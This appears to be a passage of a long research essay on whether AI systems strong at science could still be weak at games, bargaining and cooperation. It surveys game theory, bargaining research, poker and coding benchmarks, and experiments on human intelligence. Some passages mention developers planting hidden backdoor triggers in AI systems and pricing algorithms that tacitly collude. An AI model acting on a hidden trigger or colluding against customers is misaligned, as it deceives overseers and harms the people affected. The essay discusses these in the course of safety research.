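Oesterheld used this kind of case to argue that strategic interaction is partly independent of other capabilities. If training mostly makes agents good at responding to their environment, he argued on the AXRP podcast, an agent can become very good at that and still reach a bad equilibrium, because an equilibrium only requires that each agent respond well to the others.

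Oesterheld limited this claim to some problems involving games. An AI that is good at technical work should be at least as good as people at devising an algorithm to find the best equilibria of a three-player game. But it and other agents may lack a shared way of choosing between equilibria. Two Americans walking towards each other, for example, will probably both step to the right, because Americans also drive on the right. People have been playing such games for a very long time, and conventions that failed have tended to die out. Oesterheld thinks AI systems are less likely to learn in this evolutionary way, so it is harder to guess what two of them will do if they haven't trained together.

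The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that its agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have difficulty when they must treat each other as peers with their own goals.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that cooperation is not a capability that developers can scale up. Developers train AI systems on fixed text and fixed measures of reward and test them on fixed benchmarks, but people, institutions and other AIs react to what a system does. In one imagined example, three reservation systems in San Francisco each do their own task flawlessly, making phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get a meal even though tables in fully booked restaurants are empty.

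In an ordinary decision problem, the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Once a system is deployed, that chance also depends on the system's whole policy, because other agents have observed its behaviour and adapted. The more the system exploits a pattern in their past behaviour, the more reason they have to abandon it. Trivedi and colleagues describe an extreme case, an AI that can predict everything except how the world will respond to its deployment.

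This criticism applies to a way of training, so it has much less force against a system trained among agents that adapt. Trivedi and colleagues also define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones. On that definition, no single agent's ability could amount to cooperation, however skilled the agent. Agents may also harm society by playing well. One of their examples is pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. Customers lose, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* counts collusion as a failure in its own right, but the outcome benefits the sellers.

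### Why rational agents fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, has developed the argument furthest. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if all the agents would have preferred another available outcome. He argues that AGIs capable of waging such a conflict may still be unable to avoid it, a claim he labels "Capabilities aren't Sufficient". His explanation builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states go to war.

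One cause is *private information*, meaning facts about an agent's strength or willingness to fight that the others don't know. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10, and the first makes a final offer. If the second country is weak, it will accept 2 rather than fight, but if it is strong, it will fight if offered less than 5. War against a strong opponent would leave the first country with 1. If the first country thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the second is weak, offering 2 gets it 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 on average, while offering 5 gets it only 5. It therefore offers 2 and takes a 20 per cent risk of a war with a strong opponent, even though both sides would have accepted an even split to avoid that war. A strong opponent can't prevent the war by saying it is strong, because a weak one would say the same.

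Proof of strength would solve the problem, and sometimes the possibility of proof is enough. The strongest countries reveal their strength, so others can infer that a country that stays silent is not among the strongest. The next strongest then have a reason to reveal theirs, and so on. But a country may stay silent if the proof would expose a secret weapon or a weakness. Clifton suggests that AGIs could avoid this by making copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain.

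Agents can also fight because they can't *commit*, or bind themselves to a promise. A country that expects its neighbour to become much stronger may attack now because it can't rely on the neighbour's promise to stay peaceful. Two countries might both prefer drawing lots for a holy site to fighting over it, but the loser of the draw would have no reason to give the site up. Here too AGIs might do better than governments. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which AGIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

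These solutions may come too late. An AI might be able to start a destructive conflict well before it can design a successor or examine a rival's inner workings, and one that spends time making itself transparent could fall behind its competitors. Both problems should shrink as AIs become more capable. Clifton adds that some difficulties may be permanent. For example, the only way to find out how willing a very complex civilisation is to fight may be to run resource-intensive simulations of it.

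Alder and Birch, however, failed because each had to commit without knowing what the other would do, even though neither had secrets and both could keep promises. More credible commitments can make this problem worse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

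*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) gives two reasons to think that the capabilities that make an AI intelligent "don't necessarily imply" bargaining skill. First, an AI may be able to become powerful without being good at avoiding failed negotiations. Second, there may be no single rational way to act in a given game, so even arbitrarily capable agents could start from different assumptions and make incompatible demands.

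Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have failed to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, because the ability to solve some incompatibility problems is "largely orthogonal" even to bargaining skill. Two sides may use different standards of fairness, or one may believe its threat is credible while the other is sure it is a bluff. In AI systems, such differences could come from the random numbers used to start training or from the agents each system trained against.

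People also differ in their bargaining habits, and a habit that works well in one society can fail in another. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which Western university students' average offers were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

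### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

Some people expect very capable AIs to be extraordinarily good at cooperating. Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, named this the *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis*. The hypothesis, as he described it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025, is that AIs will get better at cooperating as they become more capable, until AGIs can solve even global coordination problems between them. If that is true, he said, developers can concentrate on making AI safe and aligned with its users' wishes, and leave the rest to AGI.

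Several good arguments support the hypothesis. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that an agent that can't cooperate is bad at many jobs, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem. He also asked why an insightful AI couldn't work out how to avoid conflict, as thoughtful people do. AIs can negotiate at far greater length than people would tolerate. An AI's owner can also let the other side test a copy of it, and exact copies will behave alike.

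Dafoe described some remedies that people can't use. Two parties could each put an AI delegate in a sealed box that lets out only a proposed deal or a report that there is none. The delegates could then discuss their owners' secrets without giving either owner an advantage. He also credited the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that two AIs could jointly build a third, check that it has no hidden bias towards either side, and let it make the decisions.

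Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the same point with Oesterheld as a doubt about game theory itself. People in a prisoner's dilemma can often resolve it by talking, or by building an enforcement mechanism that changes the game into one where cooperation works. Powerful AIs could presumably do the same. These remedies are largely technical inventions, which an AI that is strong at science is good at producing, so on this view a bad equilibrium is just another problem it can solve.

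In simple cases the reply is convincing. If a hunter says "stag" and the partner believes it, the partner will hunt stag, and the speaker will then want to hunt stag too. The speaker also has no reason to lie, because a hunter who goes after hare gets 0 in the table whatever the partner does.

Talk alone is not enough to secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but a conditional commitment can be. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, and each player submits a program that can read the other's code. One possible program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and defects otherwise. It earns 1 against a program that always defects and 5 against one that always cooperates, the same as always defecting would earn. Against its copy, it earns 3, while always defecting would earn 1. If these are the only three programs considered, a player never earns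 less by choosing this one than by choosing another.

Oesterheld agreed that he was much more optimistic about such games. He found it a little odd that game theory has no good model of "talking it out", which seems so easy to do.

Dafoe does not endorse the hypothesis. He expects almost any AI development to produce some cooperative skill as a by-product, because the skill is useful, but he thinks early work to improve it is still worthwhile. In the interview he also gave reasons why AIs might be worse at cooperating with each other than people are. Humans have similar bodies, upbringings and goals, so they can often guess what the other side wants. An AI may have stranger goals. It might, for example, bet a whole company on a coin toss, which most people would refuse to do. Its developer could also give it a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour. The backdoor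 could be too subtle for another AI to find, even by inspecting the system's internals.

### What the remedies leave undecided

Better inspection might eventually deal with backdoors. It would not tell Alder and Birch how to divide the 10 million.

Talking helped the hunters because each wanted the other to know the plan. But Alder wants Birch to believe that Alder will demand 6, whether or not that is true, and Birch knows this. Dafoe and colleagues make the same point about the game of chicken, where a driver who hears that the other intends to go straight may pretend not to have heard.

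Enforcement doesn't determine the division either, because a contract can enforce 6–4 as easily as 5–5. Clifton cites a theorem by Kalai and others (2010) about agents that know each other's payoffs, can make conditional commitments and can randomise together. Such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. Capable agents with these tools can therefore always find some good equilibrium, but they have many to choose from. Oesterheld told AXRP that he was most worried about asymmetric games of this kind. Symmetry makes mutual cooperation the natural choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help Alder and Birch, because they have different alternatives.

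Being good at prediction doesn't guarantee Alder a good share either. Suppose Alder can always foresee Birch's demand and responds to it perfectly. The two will never make incompatible demands, but if Birch knows that Alder can foresee its demand, it can demand 6. Alder's best response is then to take 4, since walking away would bring only 3. A company that was worse at prediction might have got 5 or 6.

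In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni describes agents that deliberately avoid learning what their rivals have committed to, so that a rival gains less by committing early to a high demand. But the rival may do the same, and then each agent must choose its demand without knowing the other's. The model lets agents use conditional programs and learn about each other before deciding, but it does not imply that they will reach an equilibrium.

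The companies might try to settle the matter by changing the game again. They could hire a mediator or build a joint AI, but they would have to specify whether a fair division means equal shares or equal gains. Drawing lots between 5–5 and 6–4 would require them to agree on the odds. Filan acknowledges that choosing between such rules becomes a "metagame", and Torges concludes that there are "incompatibility problems all the way down".

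Torges's regress shows only that the companies could disagree at every level. Two companies that disagree over money might still both accept a coin toss. Torges allows that many advanced agents may be reasonable enough to agree on principles through discussion, but he doubts that training is guaranteed to produce such agents. Clifton suggests that agents could also commit in advance to a series of fallback procedures, each used if the previous one fails. Disagreement does little harm if the agents can simply negotiate again the next day. It is most dangerous when commitments are irrevocable or the weapons are very destructive.

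*Safe Pareto improvements* limit the damage without requiring agreement about fairness. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In the main example in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, two nations are dividing territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war. Each nation keeps the demands it would have made anyway, so neither loses bargaining power, but both agree that a milder outcome will replace war if the demands clash.

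The paper behind the example, by DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), proves that each agent can secure at least the payoff of its least favourite efficient agreement. For each nation, that agreement gives the other all the territory, so the guarantee is 0 instead of −50. The result requires agents that can verify each other's strategies, know each other's payoffs and meet some mild conditions on their beliefs. The guarantee is valuable when failure is catastrophic, but it does not ensure a good deal. It adds nothing for Alder and Birch, because a clash already leaves each with 0. DiGiovanni also warns, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, that AIs or their overseers might lock in commitments that rule out such improvements.

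Torges suggests that ignorance can even help, because negotiators who can't tell which arrangement will favour them have less to fight over. He thinks today's AI developers may find it easier to agree than their more far-sighted successors. If he is right, being better at foreseeing consequences would make this part of bargaining harder.

### A missing ability or a feature of the game?

Whether general ability and multi-agent competence are separable depends on whether bad outcomes come from individual agents' poor choices or from the group's failure to coordinate. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures the two separately. An agent's *individual capability* is the share of its attainable payoff that it gets, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed. If its possible payoffs run from 0 to 10 and it gets 8, it scores 0.8. For agents that respond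 perfectly to one another, *collective capability* measures where the group's total payoff falls between that of its worst equilibrium and the highest total possible.

Two hunters who both chase hares score 1 for individual capability and 0 for collective capability, while two who catch the stag score 1 on both. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the measures are independent, meaning that one can take any value in some game while the other stays the same. They also prove that agents with perfect individual capability can lose almost all the possible gains from cooperation, even in a game with only one equilibrium.

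This is a clear case of separability in principle, but it depends largely on the definitions. Individual capability takes the others' behaviour as given, so an agent gets no credit for changing it. Persuading others, making credible promises and drafting good contracts are real skills, but the individual score excludes them unless they are moves in the game. Sourbut and colleagues note that agents with better cooperative capabilities wouldn't face a true prisoner's dilemma.

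A fairer test of whether a bad outcome reflects a lack of ability is to replace one player with the most capable agent imaginable, keep the other player and the rules the same, and see whether the replacement does better. If two hunters cannot communicate and one is certain to chase hares, no replacement for the other will catch the stag, so the bad outcome is due to the situation. But if the hunters can talk and neither thought to, a replacement who says "stag" to a willing partner gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so the original hunter lacked an ability.

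When a replacement agent would do better by inventing a contract or a method of verification, a generally capable agent has a good chance of inventing it too, because the work resembles science and programming. Such cases support the view that capable agents will become good at games, provided they notice that a contract is needed.

If no other agent, human or AI, would do better in the same position, an agent's failure is not evidence that it lacks skill. The superintelligent Kennedy who fails to avert a war, for example, might still be the best negotiator who ever lived. Oesterheld, Clifton and Torges are right that capability does not guarantee good outcomes, and this matters to the people affected. But it doesn't follow that an AI could be strong at science and weak at games.

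Alder's clash with Birch is harder to classify. If Alder had replaced its negotiator with someone who knew that Birch always insists on equal shares, the replacement would have demanded 5 and got it. The replacement would need to know more about Birch or the customs of the industry, but wouldn't need to be cleverer. An AI that had studied only science would lack that knowledge, so a mediocre negotiator with twenty years in the patent business might get a deal where the AI gets nothing.

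## Could an AI be strong at science and weak in games?

Some AI systems are already very strong at mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 that is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI followed with nine more papers, including one that determines how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size, as Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

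The question is whether a system like this could also be bad at games.

### What the system would lack

Suppose an AI matches a leading research team on problems where no other agent's choices matter, but in games it regularly does worse than an ordinary person would in the same position with the same preferences. One failed negotiation wouldn't be enough to show that the AI is weak in games, and neither would a bad equilibrium that no other player in its place could have escaped.

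An AI that was strong at science but weak in games would almost certainly be able to plan against a given forecast of what others will do, because finding a best response is a mathematical problem. It would lack the ability to model opponents, and would probably also struggle to settle on joint outcomes and work with unfamiliar partners, since both depend partly on guessing what others will do.

For example, suppose two laboratories make sealed bids for a microscope, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The microscope is worth $100,000 to the AI's laboratory. The AI knows nothing about the rival, so it treats every rival bid from zero to $80,000 as equally likely. In thousands of dollars, a bid of b then wins with probability b/80, and the expected gain is (100 − b) × b/80. This is highest at b = 50, so the AI bids $50,000. But people in the trade know that the rival always bids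 between $70,000 and $80,000. The AI loses every time, while an experienced buyer would bid just over $80,000 and gain almost $20,000.

The AI made no mistake in its calculation. If someone shows it the rival's last thirty bids and it immediately raises its own to just over $80,000, it lacked only knowledge. But if the rival starts bidding $85,000, then $90,000, and the AI keeps bidding about $80,000 long after a person would have seen what was happening, it has the information it needs but can't use it, so it lacks an ability. Either kind of system would be weak in games, but the first would be much easier to fix.

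### Why such a system seems possible

Unlike a rival bidder, nature doesn't adapt to whoever is studying it, so scientific knowledge accumulates. An AI could learn excellent methods for finding stable patterns but have no way to tell when a pattern is about to change.

Mathematics also allows automatic feedback, because a computer can check a proof. Alpöge's proof came as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for verifying logical arguments. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that nobody could read it all, but Lean's small kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. A developer can therefore have a model attempt millions of proofs and reward only those that pass. Experiments give slower and noisier feedback, but a chemist can at least repeat an experiment under the same conditions.

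The value of a move, by contrast, often depends on the opponent. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so nobody can say how good rock is without knowing what the other player tends to do. Ranking game-playing programs raises the same problem, because one program may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Ordinary ratings, like those of chess players, assume that such cycles don't happen, so Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a ranking method designed for them in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*.

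Two-player zero-sum games are partly an exception. A tester can measure a poker program's *exploitability*, which is roughly how much it loses to an opponent who plays the best response to it. An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability, whoever it plays. But this measure is much less informative outside zero-sum games. When Alder and Birch both walk away from their patent deal, they are in equilibrium, so their exploitability is also zero, even though they have given up 6 million. A developer who wanted to reward good negotiation would have to choose the other negotiators first, and a system trained with one set might do badly with another.

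Training that rewards only correct proofs also gives a model no practice with other agents. But language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, in which people bargain, bluff, flatter and reconcile. Their training data therefore contains far more about negotiation than any negotiator has read. They may still lack experience of making an offer and seeing how someone responds. We would need experiments to find out how much training on mathematics makes up for this.

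### Proposals and predictions

Some researchers have wanted to build something like this system on purpose. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes *STEM AI*, a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that its reasoning never goes beyond those problems. The aim is to keep it from learning about people, because a system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much less able to deceive anyone.

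STEM AI would therefore lack knowledge of people. It would predict a human bidder poorly, but nothing in the proposal would make it bad at chess, and it could still learn game theory, which is a branch of mathematics. It might even predict another STEM AI quite well by assuming that the other system reasons the same way.

Hubinger lists several limits of a model that considers only scientific problems. It could still build a second model that considers other things. It couldn't help align other AI systems with human wishes, because that requires thinking about humans. Its usefulness would also be narrow, although progress in areas such as protein folding could still be very valuable.

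STEM AI is part of a wider debate about whether to avoid human models. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant had already given reasons to avoid them in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Supporters of avoiding them worry that overseers could tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but could not tell honest thinking about people from attempts to manipulate them. Sceptics reply that learning to reason without learning from humans might require something like a rerun of evolution. Human feedback creates another difficulty, because a system need not learn much about people who judge only whether its physics results are correct, but will learn a good deal about how they think if they also judge how it reached those results.

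Today's leading models learned from human writing before they became strong at mathematics, so an AI that is strong at science but ignorant of people would need a very different kind of training.

The *Scientist AI* that Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is a different idea, despite its name. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both estimate their own uncertainty. The system explains the world without acting in it, so it would not take part in the auction.

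But Scientist AI could know a lot about people. The laboratory's director could ask it what the rival was likely to bid, and it might give an excellent answer. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail against AI agents, which would presumably involve predicting the consequences of those agents' actions. Scientist AI would lack agency, which is different from lacking the ability to play games or knowledge of other players. If its forecasts were good, they would be evidence against the idea that opponent modelling lags behind scientific skill.

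In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Knight Lee (2024) bases his prediction on how human abilities evolved. People are very bad at mental arithmetic, considering how much computing power a brain has, because our ancestors never needed to add large numbers. He thinks people may be almost as inefficient at engineering. A prehistoric tool had to be invented only once, after which everyone could copy it, so there was little selection for inventiveness. But strategy and wisdom mattered all the time, and evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve them. AI developers don't have that long, and Knight Lee argues that the only way to test an agent's long-term wisdom is to let it make a decision and wait years for the result.

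Seth Herd objected in a comment that people don't learn wisdom this way either. He said they learn it mostly from stories of others who succeeded or failed, which an AI can read too. Knight Lee called this a very good point but replied that the stories are a biased sample, because people pass on surprising events and leave out details that don't suit them. He guessed that decades of learning from others might make an unwise person at most one standard deviation wiser.

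Part of Knight Lee's argument applies only to long-term decisions. A poker player sees the result of a hand within a minute, and some decisions that take years to judge, such as where to drill a well, may involve no opponent. His firmest claim is only that AI is unlikely to pass humans at engineering and at strategy at exactly the same time, so the weakness could be brief. He adds that an AI that is poor at strategy could still be dangerous if it could engineer self-replicating machines.

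### Does science already involve games?

Scientists compete to make discoveries first, share equipment, divide credit and persuade reviewers, so someone might doubt that an AI could be an excellent scientist while being very bad at dealing with other agents.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a good example of this rivalry. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI. A laboratory that suspects a rival is close has to choose between checking its work once more and publishing first. The right choice depends on what the rival will do, which makes this a game, and the laboratory has a lot to lose.

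The system that finds a proof need not be the one that decides when to announce it or persuades reviewers to accept it. Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November, then messaged Anthropic's chief executive to ask whether he could announce it, because the company was about to make its stock market debut. Claude had done much of the mathematics, but people handled the timing. There was also less need to win over reviewers, since an author's reputation and a well-written introduction don't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof.

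An AI that ran a whole laboratory would have to do more of this itself, including winning grants, borrowing instruments and deciding which collaborators to trust. The objection therefore works against a fully independent AI scientist that fails in every kind of game, but not against an AI that is brilliant at the technical part of science and leaves the rest to human colleagues. Even an independent scientist may get by with modest social skills, as many good scientists who are bad at poker do, because collaborators usually want the same result and have months to sort out misunderstandings.

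### Writing a program that plays

A more serious objection is that search and proof are also the skills needed to analyse games. An AI that plays badly when it relies on its own judgement could write a program to play for it.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a game's rules and some sample play, then write a Python program that simulates the game. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), such a program must determine whose turn it is, which moves are legal, what position each move leads to, what each player can see and who wins. If the game has hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the program must also be able to generate complete histories that fit what a player has seen.

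An ordinary planning method called *Monte Carlo tree search* then chooses the moves. It uses the simulation to try many continuations from the current position, records how well each first move turns out, and spends more of its remaining trials on the promising moves. Lehrach and colleagues found that this combination matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games.

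Li and colleagues went further and had a language model improve the search method itself. Their system keeps an archive of programs, picks a promising one, has Gemini 3.5 Flash edit the code, runs the new version and records its score. The system evolves a general search procedure for every game, along with separate advice for each game, such as which positions look good. Whenever the programs master their current opponents, the best program becomes the next opponent.

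After evolving the search procedures on 50 games, the researchers compared them with 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search. Every program had 50 milliseconds per decision and the same game-specific guidance. The new procedures ranked above PUCT, a standard version, in 65 per cent of the training games, 62 per cent of 19 games not used in training, and 70 per cent of 360 model-generated games. In 17 games where the guidance came from neural networks, the new procedures and PUCT were about equal.

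This is strong evidence that a system good at programming can produce general planning methods for games. However, the evolved programs lost nearly every game against specialised engines at medium or high difficulty. Even against the easiest settings, they scored 32 to 41 per cent in Othello, at most 10 per cent in Go on a small board and at most 7 per cent in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that search improves on a program's knowledge of good positions but can't replace it.

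Their results also separate planning from opponent modelling. They measured exploitability, where lower is better, in three small games of hidden information. Evolved search reduced it in all three. They then added the component that an AI strong at science but weak in games is supposed to lack, an evolved module that guesses an opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions. Exploitability rose from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice. An opponent who knows how a player draws conclusions can mislead it. The module might still help against ordinary opponents, since exploitability assumes a perfect adversary.

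### Borrowed solvers and home-made ones

In poker, a good solver can almost completely make up for a weak player. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested language models from 2024 and 2025 against established poker algorithms in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* In Leduc poker, all eight models lost to the strongest algorithm, CFR+, which minimises regret and approaches an equilibrium by playing against itself. Some models misjudged their cards, as when GPT-4o wanted to fold a king and a ten that had about a 60 per cent chance of winning. Others correctly reasoned that they should fold, but then raised.

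The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two ways. Over 100 games of Leduc poker against CFR+, the original model lost 68.5 chips. After training on expert play and on feedback about its moves, it lost 34. When they instead taught it to consult a solver before each move, which made its own poker judgement almost irrelevant, it lost only 3.

However, Dai and colleagues supplied the solver, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could have written one. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. Eight models wrote programs that competed in six arenas, including poker and simulated tank battles. Each tournament lasted 15 rounds, and the models could study the results and revise their code between rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the eight overall, won no rounds against a program written by a human expert.

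The models also made little use of information about their rivals. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues let three of them read their opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5 won 7.8 percentage points more rounds than before, although it looked at the code in only 13 per cent of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked almost every time and did slightly worse. In the main tournaments, Claude won 71 per cent of all rounds but less than a third of those straight after a loss. Yang and colleagues see this as a failure to adapt, though part of the drop must arise because models lose more often to stronger opponents.

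The results show that being able to write working code didn't guarantee being able to write a winning player at that time. The gap may have closed since, because these models are now more than a year old and the systems that proved theorems in November 2026 are much better at programming.

A home-made player can also fail more subtly, through errors in its simulation that testing misses. Lehrach and colleagues checked their simulations against randomly played games, but *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that passing this kind of test doesn't ensure good play. For instance, a chess simulation that got promotion wrong could be right about nearly every move in random games, where pawns seldom reach the far side of the board. A strong opponent would reach the endgame and beat a player that relied on this simulation.

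### Problems nobody has specified

A programmer who leaves a rule out of a chess program can look it up, but Alder's negotiation with Birch has no rulebook. Birch might ask for another week, bring in a third company, or hint that it will go to the newspapers, and someone must decide which of these possibilities to include in the program. The payoffs are also uncertain, since even Birch may not know how much it minds an unequal deal. Even if the AI gets all of this right, the solver won't determine which equilibrium Alder should aim for.

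In his AXRP interview, Oesterheld similarly distinguished well-defined technical problems from the more conceptual ones he usually works on. With the conceptual ones, he said, one can't just specify the problem and have the system return the correct answer. Filan pointed out that the AI would only have to do as well as people could if they tried, and Oesterheld agreed that this was the more important claim. People have no general theory for choosing between equal shares and equal gains either. They manage because they know the customs of their trade and can often tell when the other side is about to leave.

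A capable AI could learn many of those customs by reading, and it could treat a rival's past behaviour as data. An AI that is good at statistics needs no special talent for auctions if it has thirty old bids for microscopes to study. It would be most likely to do worse than a person when it meets a new counterpart with no record to study, the rules are unwritten, and it has only a few exchanges to notice that its first guess was wrong.

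## Intelligence and strategic skill in people and apes

Researchers can test how closely general ability and game skill go together in people by giving the same people an intelligence test and a game. In *Raven's Progressive Matrices*, a leading intelligence test, each question shows a visual pattern with a missing piece, and the person picks the piece that completes it. No other agent's choices affect the right answer, so the test measures one narrow part of general problem-solving ability.

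### Guessing what others will guess

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave a 60-question Raven test to 780 students at the University of Arizona, who then played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won $6. The same three people played ten rounds and saw everyone's numbers after each one.

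The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but 0 is often a poor choice against real people. If one player picks 0 and the other two pick 30 and 50, the average is about 27 and the target about 19, so the player who picked 30 wins. A good player has to judge how far the others have thought ahead.

*Level-k reasoning* classifies players by how many steps they reason about one another's thinking. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering what the others will do. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In Gill and Prowse's version, a level-0 player copies the group's average from the previous round, and each higher level picks 0.7 times the number chosen by the level below. If the average was 40, levels 0 to 3 pick 40, 28, 20 and 14 after rounding.

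The researchers compared students in the top and bottom halves of the test scores. In the first round, the two halves chose almost the same numbers, averaging 42.9 and 43.6. By the last round, the average choice was 4.3 in groups of only high scorers and 8.2 in groups of only low scorers. Over the last two rounds, the high-scoring groups were exactly at the equilibrium 29 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the low-scoring groups.

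In mixed groups, high and low scorers competed for the same prize, so their earnings show more directly who played better. High scorers earned $3.56 more than low scorers over the ten rounds, in which the average player earned $20. Their estimated average level was 1.76, against 1.52 for low scorers. High scorers also modelled their opponents to some extent. Their average level rose to 1.97 when they knew both opponents were high scorers too, whereas low scorers didn't adjust to their opponents' ability.

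Personality also predicted winnings. Gill and Prowse measured the personalities of 270 of the students. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of agreeableness and emotional stability earned about 13 cents more per round, while a student whose Raven score was one standard deviation higher earned about 11 cents more, or 6 per cent. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.07). These students played only against others in their own half, so the comparison probably understates the effect of intelligence.

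The tie in the first round suggests that high scorers were better at learning from feedback but knew no more than others about how strangers would play at first. This may not hold in general, since Burnham and colleagues found in 2009 that people with higher test scores chose lower numbers in a similar game played only once.

### Intelligence and cooperation

A round of the guessing game usually has only one winner, but in many games everyone can do well. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied several such games with 792 students. In the main sessions, students took a Raven test and returned two days later to play against others whose scores were in the same half as theirs. The researchers generally didn't tell students how the groups were formed.

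One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner. A player who defected against a cooperator therefore gained 2 immediately. If the partner then defected for good, the player lost 23 in each later round, for an expected loss of 69 over an average of three more rounds.

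Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. The rate then rose to 80–90 per cent among high scorers but stayed at about 40 per cent among low scorers. Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap to low scorers defecting more often right after a round in which both players had cooperated. They compare this to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. Each lapse provoked retaliation, so small differences in reliability grew into large differences in cooperation. On this account, intelligence helped people stick to a plan, which is a different skill from understanding the other player.

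When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, except in one unusual session, so high scorers weren't simply more generous.

Intelligence also made no significant difference to how well people coordinated in two other games. In a repeated stag hunt, both groups soon settled on hunting the stag. In a game like the one about the café and the museum, players earned 48 at their own favourite place and 25 at the other player's. Both groups learned to take turns, though the more intelligent group learned slightly faster. Intelligence mattered most when players had to resist an immediate gain, and much less when they had to settle on one of several equilibria. But these games have simple solutions that most students can find, as Proto and colleagues point out. More intelligent people might still do better in a complicated negotiation.

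A player's results also depended on who else was in the session. In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose over time among both. Cooperation was about 14 per cent lower in sessions of low scorers alone, and each player earned about 3.5 units less per round. *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2021), by the same three researchers, also studied mixed groups. Players there chose less forgiving strategies where mistakes were more common.

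Greater intelligence can even hinder cooperation and coordination. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In a version of the meeting game where the two outcomes were not very unequal, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, which reduced coordination.

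### Does a person's level carry over?

If people have a general strategic ability, someone who thinks several steps ahead in one game should also do so in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (2015) with 116 students at Ohio State University. The students played ten games of two kinds and saw no results until the end.

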